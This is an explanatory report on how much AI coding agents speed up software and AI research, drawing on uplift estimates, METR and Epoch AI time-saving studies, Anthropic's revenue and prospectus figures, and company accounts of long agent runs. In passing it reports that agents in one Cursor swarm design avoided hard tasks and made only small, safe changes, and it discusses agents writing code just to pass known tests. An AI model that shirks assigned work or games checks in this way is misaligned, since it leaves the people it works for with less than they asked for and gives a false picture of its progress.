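Kwa's 2.5 looks somewhat high on this evidence. If coding is half of the job, an uplift of 2.5 requires a 6.25-fold rise in real code output. That is only about a fifth below the eightfold figure, and Kwa's own rough correction for wordiness is much bigger. But all of these numbers leave out any help AI gives with the non-coding half of the job. If AI made that half 1.3 times more productive, the estimates of 2.83 and 2.09 would rise to 3.22 and about 2.4. A range of 1.5 to 2.5 seems easier to defend than any single value. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 is near the bottom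 of that range. Its earlier date explains little of the difference from Kwa's, since Kwa's simple model already gives 2.4 for the 5.8-fold rise of early 2026.

### Research speeds up less than researchers

When an AI lab's researchers work faster, its research speeds up by a smaller factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas and coding agents don't supply more of it. Greenblatt's rough formula for the pace of AI research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers work 2.83 times as fast, which is Kwa's figure, and compute stays constant, research moves about 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research.

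The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt thinks 0.7 or 0.3 for labour would also be somewhat plausible. These would put the gain from Kwa's figure at about 2.1 or 1.4. He also estimates that research into better methods drives about two-thirds of AI progress, while bigger training runs drive the rest. If so, research that is 1.77 times faster makes overall AI progress about 1.5 times faster.

Anthropic's published estimate is lower. In the system card for Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, it said that AI had sped up its progress by an amount "well short of" a sustained doubling, as Kwa quotes it. Anthropic also reports its staff's estimate of a fourfold uplift there and says it takes that estimate seriously. But it calculates that overall progress is less than twice as fast, and that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it sees, or about 40. If progress rises as a fixed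 power of uplift, an uplift of 4 would then make progress only about 1.3 times faster. Greenblatt finds this very hard to believe and expects a doubling at an uplift of about 5. Kwa notes that Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell which of its assumptions differ from theirs.

A high figure would help Anthropic advertise its models, but a doubling of the pace of progress is also a threshold in its safety policy, which gives it a reason to prefer a low one. The company does offer some evidence that could have turned out differently. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

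### Using language models to estimate the hours

Another way to measure uplift is to estimate how long a finished piece of work would have taken without AI and compare that with the time it took. Asking experts for thousands of these estimates would cost too much, so two groups used language models, called LLM judges, to make them.

In a study from early 2026, METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced that January. An LLM judge read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the output without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, measured as the number of ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, with a median of 3.9 among the seven staff.

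The person with the largest time saving, a factor of 11.6, wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, let agents run for one to three hours or more, and often had over ten terminal sessions open. On average he had more than two main agents active at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. He also used Claude Code for over 11 hours a day. This suggests that running agents in parallel saves a lot of time, although a larger share of his extra work may have been of low value.

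METR calls its result a soft upper bound on true uplift, partly because the transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to an agent. Someone who is four times faster for four hours of coding and no faster in four hours of meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done overall. Most of the 34 judge time estimates that METR compared with human ones were also too high, though typically within a factor of two or three. When several staff estimated their own time savings over a few days, every answer was below the figure calculated from the transcripts.

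Much of the work also consisted of Cadillac tasks. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that three and a half of them wouldn't have existed without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated hours. In the most extreme transcript METR examined, a user sent two messages and had the agent evaluate 23 tools for organising knowledge. The judge estimated that this would have taken a person 785 minutes, which gave a time-saving factor of 196. Without an agent, a person would probably have looked at only three or four of the tools.

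METR counted time in ten-minute windows, which also adds some error. It counted no time for a window someone spent reading the agent's code without typing, which makes the saving look larger. But it counted the full ten minutes for a window with a single short message.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to OpenAI's Codex repository, where the code is public and anyone can repeat the analysis. It focused on 41 core contributors between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models from different companies each estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would have needed to write each merged pull request without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, spread the hours evenly over the days the contributor worked on the change, and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

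In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of these working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without assistance. A year later, the share was 8%. Even the most productive engineer could not do that much by hand in a day, so the question for those days is whether the estimates and dates are right.

The path between the two figures was uneven:

| Quarter | Working days in the sample | Days with at least 12 hours' worth | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
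|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (part) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (part) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2% at the start represents just two days. The second half of 2025 is a better baseline because it covers 1,000 working days. The share then was about 0.9%, so the rise is about ninefold. Most of it came after the end of 2025, when Anthropic's merged code also grew fastest. Two rival labs, one measured by its own staff and the other by outsiders, therefore show a similar jump.

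The level of the estimates is less certain than the trend. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, which is enough to move many days across the 24-hour line. The method would also credit a week's work to one day if a contributor saved it all on the last day. Epoch AI had no independent record of working hours to check the estimates against. These errors could produce the rise only if they had grown a great deal in 2026.

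Epoch AI's figure is an upper bound on the time saved for the same reason as METR's. The judges estimate how long it would take to reproduce exactly the code that the engineers merged, but without AI the engineers would have built less, or something simpler. Days with very high estimates were also not typical. Even in the latest quarter, the work merged on three-quarters of working days would have taken less than 12 hours without AI, although some contributors may have spent part of those days on code outside the public repository.

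## Revenue and spending on coding agents

Payment records are firmer evidence than estimates of how long work would have taken without AI, which depend on somebody's judgement. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest cause of the growth. Anthropic's claims are also unusually easy to check because, after months of announcing revenue figures that outsiders couldn't test, it had to publish accounts in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

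### What Claude Code earns

Claude Code went on general release in May 2025. By November its run-rate revenue, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, had passed $1 billion, according to the finance site inter.capital. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that the figure was over $2.5 billion, or about $200 million a month, and had more than doubled since the start of the year (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Weekly users had also doubled in those six weeks, so most of the growth seems to have come from new users, not from existing users spending more.

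Anthropic's total run-rate at the time was $14 billion, so Claude Code made up about 18% of it. Months later, when the total had reached $65 billion, the Morningstar analyst was still citing the February figure for Claude Code, so there was probably no newer official one. At the same 18% share, Claude Code would account for $14 billion to $15 billion of the $81 billion run-rate Anthropic reported for October. That is only an extrapolation, and it is too low if Claude Code has grown faster than the rest of the company.

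Claude Code's revenue differs from Anthropic's total revenue from coding. Rival products such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot also offer Anthropic's models, and Anthropic charges for that use separately. Claude Code's revenue also includes some non-coding work, because some customers use it for documents and data analysis. Still, a figure in the prospectus suggests that coding accounts for much of the heavy spending. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that companies pay less than $75 a month on average for each non-coding user of Claude. At that price, a customer would need more than 11,000 such users to spend $10 million a year, yet about 250 customers spend at least that much. Most of them are presumably paying for coding, or for Claude models that run inside their own products.

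These figures have been checked to different degrees. American rules require a company to have its annual accounts audited before it can sell shares, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the accounts for 2026 so far are unaudited. The run-rates come from Anthropic's internal data, which *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) says no outside party has verified.

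| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.585 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.242 billion | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Anthropic's run-rate, 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | Company-stated |
| Claude Code's run-rate, February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | Company-stated |
| Claude Code's run-rate, November 2025 | About $1 billion | Second-hand report |

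### Checking the run-rates against the accounts

Anthropic calculates its run-rate by multiplying the past 28 days' usage fees by 13 and adding the month's subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). If customers paid $1 billion in usage fees over the 28 days and $250 million in monthly subscriptions, the run-rate would be $13 billion plus $3 billion, or $16 billion.

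For a fast-growing company, the run-rate is much higher than the revenue in any year's accounts. Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, less than half of the run-rate it reported a month later. Reporting a run-rate is legitimate as long as readers don't mistake it for actual annual revenue.

A single unusual month can also distort the run-rate. Willison relays an Axios story in which an unnamed AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to limit its employees' use. Scaled up to a year, that spending would add more than $6 billion to the run-rate. The story deserves some doubt, because half a billion dollars was at least an eighth of Anthropic's monthly revenue that spring, and it supposedly came from one customer who hadn't meant to spend it.

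Anthropic reported that its run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February 2026 and more than $30 billion on 6 April (Willison, 2026). On 28 May it announced that the figure had passed $47 billion earlier that month (Anthropic, 2026). These run-rates can be checked against the accounts in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, which gave revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year, according to Rijo (2026).

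First-half revenue was nearly a third below $23.5 billion, which is half of the $47 billion run-rate. A gap is expected because Anthropic was much smaller in January than in May. The table below assumes that the run-rate grew by a steady percentage between the stated dates, reached $47 billion in mid-May and then stayed flat until July. Dividing each month's closing run-rate by 12 gives a rough figure for that month's revenue.

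| Month of 2026 | Approximate run-rate at the end of the month | Implied revenue for the month |
|---|---|---|
| January | $12.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| February | $17.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| March | $27.5 billion | $2.3 billion |
| April | $39.8 billion | $3.3 billion |
| May | $47 billion | $3.9 billion |
| June | $47 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Total | | $15.9 billion |

The total is within 3% of the revenue in the prospectus. The first-quarter estimate of $4.8 billion is even closer to Sacra's figure of $4.73 billion. Growth probably continued after mid-May, since Sacra puts the run-rate at $65 billion in July. If the run-rate rose smoothly to that level by mid-July, the half-year total would be about $17.4 billion, which is 7% above the prospectus figure, so the actual revenue lies between the two estimates.

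This method is too crude to detect an exaggeration of a few per cent, but it would have detected a large one. If the true run-rates had been two-thirds of what Anthropic claimed, its first-half revenue would have been about $11 billion.

Nobody can run the same test on the $81 billion run-rate for October until Anthropic reports its fourth quarter. Ehsan calculates that the run-rate rose about 14% that month. Anthropic warns in the filing that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

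### Zitron's doubts and Willison's reply

Willison recounts that Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent critic of the AI industry, was extremely sceptical of the $30 billion figure in April. In May, Willison replied to people who dismissed such numbers because they came from Anthropic. He argued that the company had put them in its fundraising announcements, and that lying to investors who had just handed over $65 billion would be securities fraud. He added that the real numbers would come out anyway when Anthropic filed to go public.

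Willison's second point is stronger. Companies sometimes commit fraud, but few would invent a number shortly before publishing accounts that could expose it. On 1 June, three days after Willison's post, Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus.

The accounts support Willison, showing that customers were paying at about the rate Anthropic had claimed. Some doubt remains because the accounts for 2026 are unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission hasn't "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". But the company and the banks selling its shares can be sued over false statements in the prospectus, and to keep up a false revenue figure for three quarters, Anthropic would also have had to fake its cash receipts.

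Sacra reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking the company's usage policy or commercial terms. This revenue is less secure than the rest because Anthropic loses it whenever it enforces those rules.

A sceptic can also accept the revenue figures but doubt that the revenue will last. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic is now a business with satisfied customers, but that it is still unclear whether it can grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. This uncertainty matters a great deal to shareholders but has little bearing on whether the agents work, since a company can sell a useful product and still go bankrupt by ordering more computing power than it can afford.

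### Gross revenue, net revenue and double counting

Some customers buy Claude directly from Anthropic, and others buy it through a cloud company such as Amazon, which keeps part of the price. Suppose a bank spends $100 on Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $20 of costs under gross accounting, or $80 of revenue under net accounting, with the same profit either way. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses the gross method, which makes its headline figures larger than those of competitors that report net revenue.

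If a second AI lab made the same sale on the same terms but used net accounting, it would report 20% less revenue from the bank, even though the bank spent the same amount. So a gap between Anthropic's headline revenue and that of a lab that reports net revenue may come partly from the accounting.

The gross figure is arguably the better measure of what customers think coding agents are worth, because the bank in the example was willing to pay $100 regardless of how the sellers divided it.

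Adding up the revenues of several companies can also count the same spending twice. If developers pay a coding product $100 million and that product pays Anthropic $70 million for its model, the two companies correctly report $170 million of revenue between them, even though the developers spent only $100 million.

This may have happened on a large scale in 2025. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports, citing Reuters' account of the prospectus, that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue that year, or about $550 million. Some investors had guessed earlier that Anthropic's two biggest customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody has confirmed it. If they were right, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two other coding companies, which could also count that money as part of their own sales or were spending it on their users' behalf.

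The overlap is probably a smaller share of the total now. No customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and Cursor has built one of its own models, Composer 2.5, on an openly available Chinese model. Still, the combined revenue of Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot is not an accurate measure of what people spend on coding agents.

### Do the payments show that the agents are useful?

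The argument from adoption assumes that firms wouldn't keep paying for agents that don't help them. Anthropic's pricing makes this more convincing than it would be for most business software. A firm that buys a year's licence pays even if nobody uses the program, but about 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage fees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of its customers can also cut their use or leave with little or no notice. These customers can therefore stop paying soon after deciding that the agents don't help.

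But people can pay for reasons other than value. For instance, Yann LeCun suggested that the price may be artificially low. That was a fair description of Anthropic in the last quarter of 2025, when it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 per dollar, but this fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when the company rented $5 billion of expensive computing power at short notice.

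These ratios include the computing that Anthropic uses for research, so the cost of serving customers is lower still. Kahn puts it at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, or about 15% of revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over nine months, but that included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. On average, customers now cover the cost of what they use and most of the cost of the research. Sales also grew fastest while revenue per dollar of computing was rising, which would be surprising if Anthropic had bought its growth with below-cost prices.

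Individual plans could still be subsidised. Anthropic's most expensive personal plan costs $200 a month however much of the allowance a subscriber uses, and the heaviest users may well cost more than that to serve. But subscriptions of every kind bring in only 21% of revenue, so they can't account for most of the spending.

Trial budgets are harder to rule out. Managers who have been told to try AI may spend freely for a year and then lose interest. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 in September 2026. Over 90% of these customers therefore crossed the threshold within the past year, and many may not yet have faced a hard decision about their budget.

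The best evidence about older customers is net revenue retention, which compares what a group of existing customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. A figure above 100% means that spending increases outweighed cuts and departures. Anthropic reports about 900%, a ninefold increase that would be unusual if the customers had been disappointed by their trials.

But an average like this can hide many failures. Suppose ten customers each spent $100,000 last year. If nine leave and the tenth now spends $9 million, retention is 900%. Spending among Anthropic's real customers can't be that concentrated, since many of them now spend large sums, but the figure doesn't show what proportion of customers stayed.

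Anthropic's revenue is concentrated, but among thousands of organisations. Sacra reports that the company's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its other customers provided about $25 billion, nearly ten times what the whole company earned in the same months of 2025. The 11,900 larger customers provided 74% of the past year's revenue, and some 40 million smaller ones provided the rest.

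### Usage targets and firms that cut back

Employers can also press their staff to use the tools, as the accounts from Meta, Amazon and Block suggest. When a company pays by usage, a target for AI use can turn pointless work into revenue for the AI lab. For example, an engineer who asks an agent to rewrite a file three times to meet a quota generates three times as much in fees as one rewrite would.

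It is hard to say how much of the total comes from such targets. They should matter less as the bills grow, because a finance department that ignores $20 a month per employee will eventually ask about $2,000. Some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Forrester, a technology advisory firm, doesn't name them in that passage, but it tells its clients to avoid long contracts. A firm could cut back over cost even if the agents work, for example if they are worth the money for difficult repairs but not for routine ones.

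Sacra describes one customer, the contract-review software company Spellbook, that shifted much of its model budget from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook kept buying AI but wanted to avoid a rival. Its case shows how quickly a customer can switch, and so how little Anthropic can rely on inertia to keep its customers.

Customers also seem to notice quality. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when the company's models were weaker relative to the competition, because users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. If he is right about the models, buyers were responding to how well the product worked, which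 people who are only meeting a quota have little reason to do.

Azhar reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This fits the same explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem, because products often switch their users to the newest model automatically. Some of these customers therefore never chose the newer model themselves.

This evidence makes it very unlikely that low prices, experiments and pressure from managers explain most of the revenue. Fear of falling behind competitors is harder to rule out, because a company with this fear can keep paying for a long time without measuring what it gets.

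### Paying for an agent while watching it

Even if every customer is rational and well informed, payments are weaker evidence of what coding agents can do than the totals suggest. An engineer who costs an employer $200,000 a year costs roughly $100 an hour, so a $200 monthly plan pays for itself if it saves two hours a month, just over 1% of the engineer's working time. At $2,000 a month, the agent has to save 20 hours, or about 12%. It could easily save that much even if a person reads every line it writes.

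By the same arithmetic, if all of Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate came from coding, the agents would have to save customers as much work as about 400,000 such engineers do in a year for customers to break even. That is a substantial amount of labour, but it could be made up of small savings for many millions of people. It is also only a minimum, since customers may be getting far more value than they pay for, and revenue doesn't measure the difference.

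Revenue also doesn't measure how many tasks agents finish. Anthropic's usage fees depend on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Its Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Reading makes up most of the bill because the harness sends the whole record of the session to the model at every step. A task that takes 50 steps, with an average record of 60,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens written per step, uses 3 million tokens of reading and 50,000 of writing. That costs $13 at list prices, before any discount for text the model has already read. The price is the same if the agent fails, and the bill doubles if the developer starts again.

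Better agents can bring in less money. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, as Rijo reports. A customer with a fixed list of tasks would therefore pay 40% less for a better model. Anthropic estimates that price cuts alone reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue still rose because customers gave the models much more work.

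What developers pay also hardly changes with how closely they supervise the work. They bought GitHub's Copilot for years when it was only an autocomplete tool that couldn't run tests. Today a developer who approves each of an agent's 50 steps pays the same for the tokens as one who lets it complete a pull request unsupervised. Anthropic does charge for time in one service, where it hosts the agents itself, but the fee is eight cents an hour, so an overnight run adds less than a dollar.

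## Company reports of long unattended runs

AI companies also publish accounts of single impressive runs, which offer evidence that revenue doesn't about how long an agent can work without help. Anthropic reported a run of more than 30 hours in September 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic and Cursor, whose coding product competes with Claude Code, had published the code from runs of one to two weeks. These are the most vivid cases of agents working for long periods, but the companies chose which runs to describe, and a run's length can mean several things.

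### Three meanings of "a 30-hour run"

Suppose an engineer gives an agent a task at six in the evening and answers one question from it at ten, and the agent finishes at four in the morning. The agent ran for ten hours, and its longest stretch without human help was six hours. If a skilled person would have done the work in three hours, someone could describe the same run as a ten-hour run, six hours of autonomy or a three-hour task.

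Running time is the easiest of the three to inflate, even when the agent isn't slow or stuck. A few lines of code can restart an agent every time it stops, so that it runs until somebody turns it off. Time without help depends partly on the person, because anyone can leave an agent alone overnight, and it matters only if the result is good. Human working time is the most informative measure, but somebody has to estimate it.

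A model's time horizon can be much shorter than the time agents using it spend on a project. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but a team of agents using that model worked on a C compiler for two weeks.

### The claims of autumn 2025

The 30-hour figure comes from a single sentence in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, which credits the model with "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". The company didn't name a task, publish code or count the times a person stepped in, and Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, also noted the lack of specific details about the tasks. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reported that the model had built an entire application with "minimal oversight", and that Opus 4, released four months earlier, could manage only seven hours.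 *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, another news report, put the output at about 11,000 lines and added that the model stopped only when it had completed the task.

A model can write 11,000 lines in about an hour, so most of the 30 hours went to something else, which could have been careful testing or repeated failure.

OpenAI made a similar claim on 19 November 2025 in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*, reporting that its new model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long session eventually exceeds that limit. OpenAI said it trained the model to shorten the record whenever it nears the limit, keeping the most important parts, and then continue working. This process, called compaction, removes a technical limit on running time, but an agent can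 still spend the extra hours repeating itself without making progress.

OpenAI wrote that the model will "ultimately deliver a successful result", but gave no success rate. The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* that OpenAI shared no details of the work. OpenAI also advised developers to review the agent's work before using it in production. Neither company estimated how long a person would have needed. The two claims are probably true because nothing about them is hard to achieve, but that also makes them weak evidence of capability.

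### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced in a post that a swarm of agents had built a web browser that "kind of works" while running for a week without human intervention. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post got more than 6 million views. Cursor also published the code, so outsiders could examine it.

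In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin gives Cursor's account of the project. The first design let agents of equal rank claim tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, so 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. A second design without locks ran more reliably, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. In the third design, planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each completed one task without regard to the rest, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each new cycle started afresh, which limited the agents' drift from the goal.

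With this design, hundreds of workers wrote over a million lines in 1,000 files in nearly a week. That is about 100 lines a minute, day and night, so nobody at Cursor can have read the code as it appeared. Lin doesn't state the cost, but he mentions trillions of tokens, which would come to hundreds of thousands of dollars even at ten cents per million.

The browser could display real pages, but with visible faults. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a repost of Simon Willison's comments, describes a garbled tab name and a mostly correct Google homepage with unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus icon. Willison had recently predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and thought he might have been three years too cautious. Cursor later gave a more reserved assessment in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, which calls the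 browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

Truell's phrase "without any human intervention" applies to the week of the run but not to the preparation. People had already tried and discarded two ways of organising the agents. Lin says that getting the agents to coordinate took extensive experimentation with prompts, and that the prompts mattered more than the harness or the model. Browser projects also have unusually good guidance from existing conformance suites, collections of tests for whether a browser behaves correctly, which Willison calls the "cheat code" for such a project. Lin doesn't say whether the agents used these tests, or how far the browser relies on existing libraries.

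A different Cursor run lasted the longest, at more than three weeks, and was arguably closer to ordinary work. Agents moved part of Cursor's own product from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the company's automated checks but still needed careful review when Lin described it. Cursor had already merged the code from a smaller job, in which an agent made the video rendering in an upcoming product 25 times faster.

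### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described having 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can carry out. The compiler could compile Linux, an operating system with an enormous codebase. Carlini's report, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, discloses much more than the announcements of 2025. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code, which Anthropic published.

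Each agent worked in a loop on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by creating a small text file, did the work, merged its changes with those of the other agents and deleted the file. The loop then started a new session, with no information about earlier work except what was in the code and the agents' notes. No agent was in charge. Sixteen agents running continuously for two weeks would work a total of 5,376 hours, so the two-week run consisted of many sessions that lasted less than three hours on average.

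The compiler can build a version of Linux that starts up on three families of processor. It also compiles several large programs, including the Postgres database and the video game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard collections. Carlini is equally clear about what it can't do:

- One early stage of starting Linux on a PC requires very compact code. Claude's version came to more than 60 kilobytes against a limit of 32, so the compiler hands that stage to GCC, a long-established free compiler.
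- The programs that turn its output into a finished file were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- Even with every optimisation turned on, the compiled programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with none.
- By the end, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the faults and didn't fully succeed.

Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention", but he says most of his own effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good test collections, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents began to break existing features, he added automatic checks that prevented this.

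Carlini's most important contribution came when the agents got stuck compiling Linux. All 16 kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's work. Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could compile more of those files with GCC until it isolated the one causing the failure. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

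Nobody wrote code for the agents during the two weeks, but they did have help. They also had a finished program that already did the job, which they could use to find their mistakes. Most software projects have no such program. Carlini cut off the agents' internet access, but the model had very probably seen the code of other C compilers in training.

Outside programmers were mostly impressed. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises his review as generally positive and draws from it the lesson that AI automates implementation and makes design and judgement more important. In the Hacker News thread *We tasked Opus 4.6 using agent teams to build a C Compiler*, an engineer who had spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang to compile Linux treated the result as a real milestone. He added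 that it was still uncertain whether the compiled code was correct, and that the same is true of the compilers professionals use.

Another programmer on Hacker News offered to write a non-optimising C compiler for the same $20,000, in perhaps 15,000 lines, though not within a week. The offer is a fair criticism of the amount of code, but it didn't include compiling Linux for several kinds of processor. Another reader replied that $20,000 was far below the market rate.

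Carlini's best evidence may be his comparison with earlier Claude models, which he gave the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. A lucky choice of project can't easily explain the improvement, because the goal stayed the same, but Carlini may also have become better at preparing the tests.

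### A shorter run with a stricter test

Cursor's next published experiment, later in 2026, had a four-hour time limit. Lin gave the swarm the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and told it to write the whole program in another programming language. The agents had no internet access and no copy of SQLite. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, and never told the agents about the test.

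Lin compared the old swarm with a redesigned one, using four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, and all four versions eventually reached 100%. The old swarm's scores ranged from 11% to 77%. Cursor paused one of the old swarm's runs before the two-hour mark because it was so disordered, with more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes. That run had made commits about 70 times as fast as its successor.

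Costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565, depending mainly on which model did the routine work. With one combination of models, both swarms passed the full test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. If a company had reported only the number of lines, the worse system would have looked more than six times as productive.

The hidden test makes this stronger evidence than the browser, since the agents couldn't write code just to pass it. But the test checks only whether queries return the right answers, so a perfect score doesn't prove, for instance, that the database would keep its data when the power fails. SQLite's code has also been public for decades, so the models had probably seen it in training. And outsiders can't inspect the versions behind the scores, because the code that Cursor published comes from an extra single-model run, which the company graded only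 informally.

### Two cases from inside Anthropic

Other evidence comes from Anthropic's daily work rather than from tasks set as demonstrations. In April 2026, Claude made 800 error fixes that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a human four years, the company's largest claim about human working time. The stated reason is that solving other people's bugs is slow and people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar code in mind.

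Four years is roughly 8,000 working hours, or about ten hours for each of the 800 fixes. If the fixes were largely separate, Claude needed to do a day's work 800 times, which is about what we would expect from a model with a 12-hour time horizon. That is very valuable to a company with a backlog, but it is a different ability from planning and finishing a single project that takes years.

The estimate is also a guess by one person, who supervised the work. Anthropic hasn't said how many attempted fixes failed or how closely the engineer checked the rest. If all 800 fixes shipped over a month of ordinary working days, one reviewer would have had about 13 minutes for each. The thousandfold fall in errors is better evidence than the four-year estimate because it was measured, though only Anthropic can see the measurements.

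The second case was much shorter but shows more impressive reasoning. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude went through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

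So the agent's running time was perhaps a tenth of the human working time, whereas a slow 30-hour run might take longer than a person would. The problem suited an agent well because each test had a clear result and Claude could try settings faster than a person. Anthropic hasn't said whether the engineer gave any hints during the run.

### Records that anyone can check

Readers have to trust Anthropic about its internal work, but anyone can check the results behind two mathematical records that companies broke in September 2026. In 1991 the security company RSA published a list of very large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to find the primes. Finding them takes enormous amounts of computing, but checking an answer takes one multiplication.

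The factoring record had stood since 2020, when a team factored the 250-digit RSA-250. That took about 2,700 years of processor time across tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, posted a factor of the 260-digit RSA-260. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 270 decimal digits (896 is its length in bits). *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks these records, still listed RSA-896 as the largest number factored on 1 December.

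Weis (2026) prints the number and both factors in *RSA-896*, so a computer can check the multiplication in an instant. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

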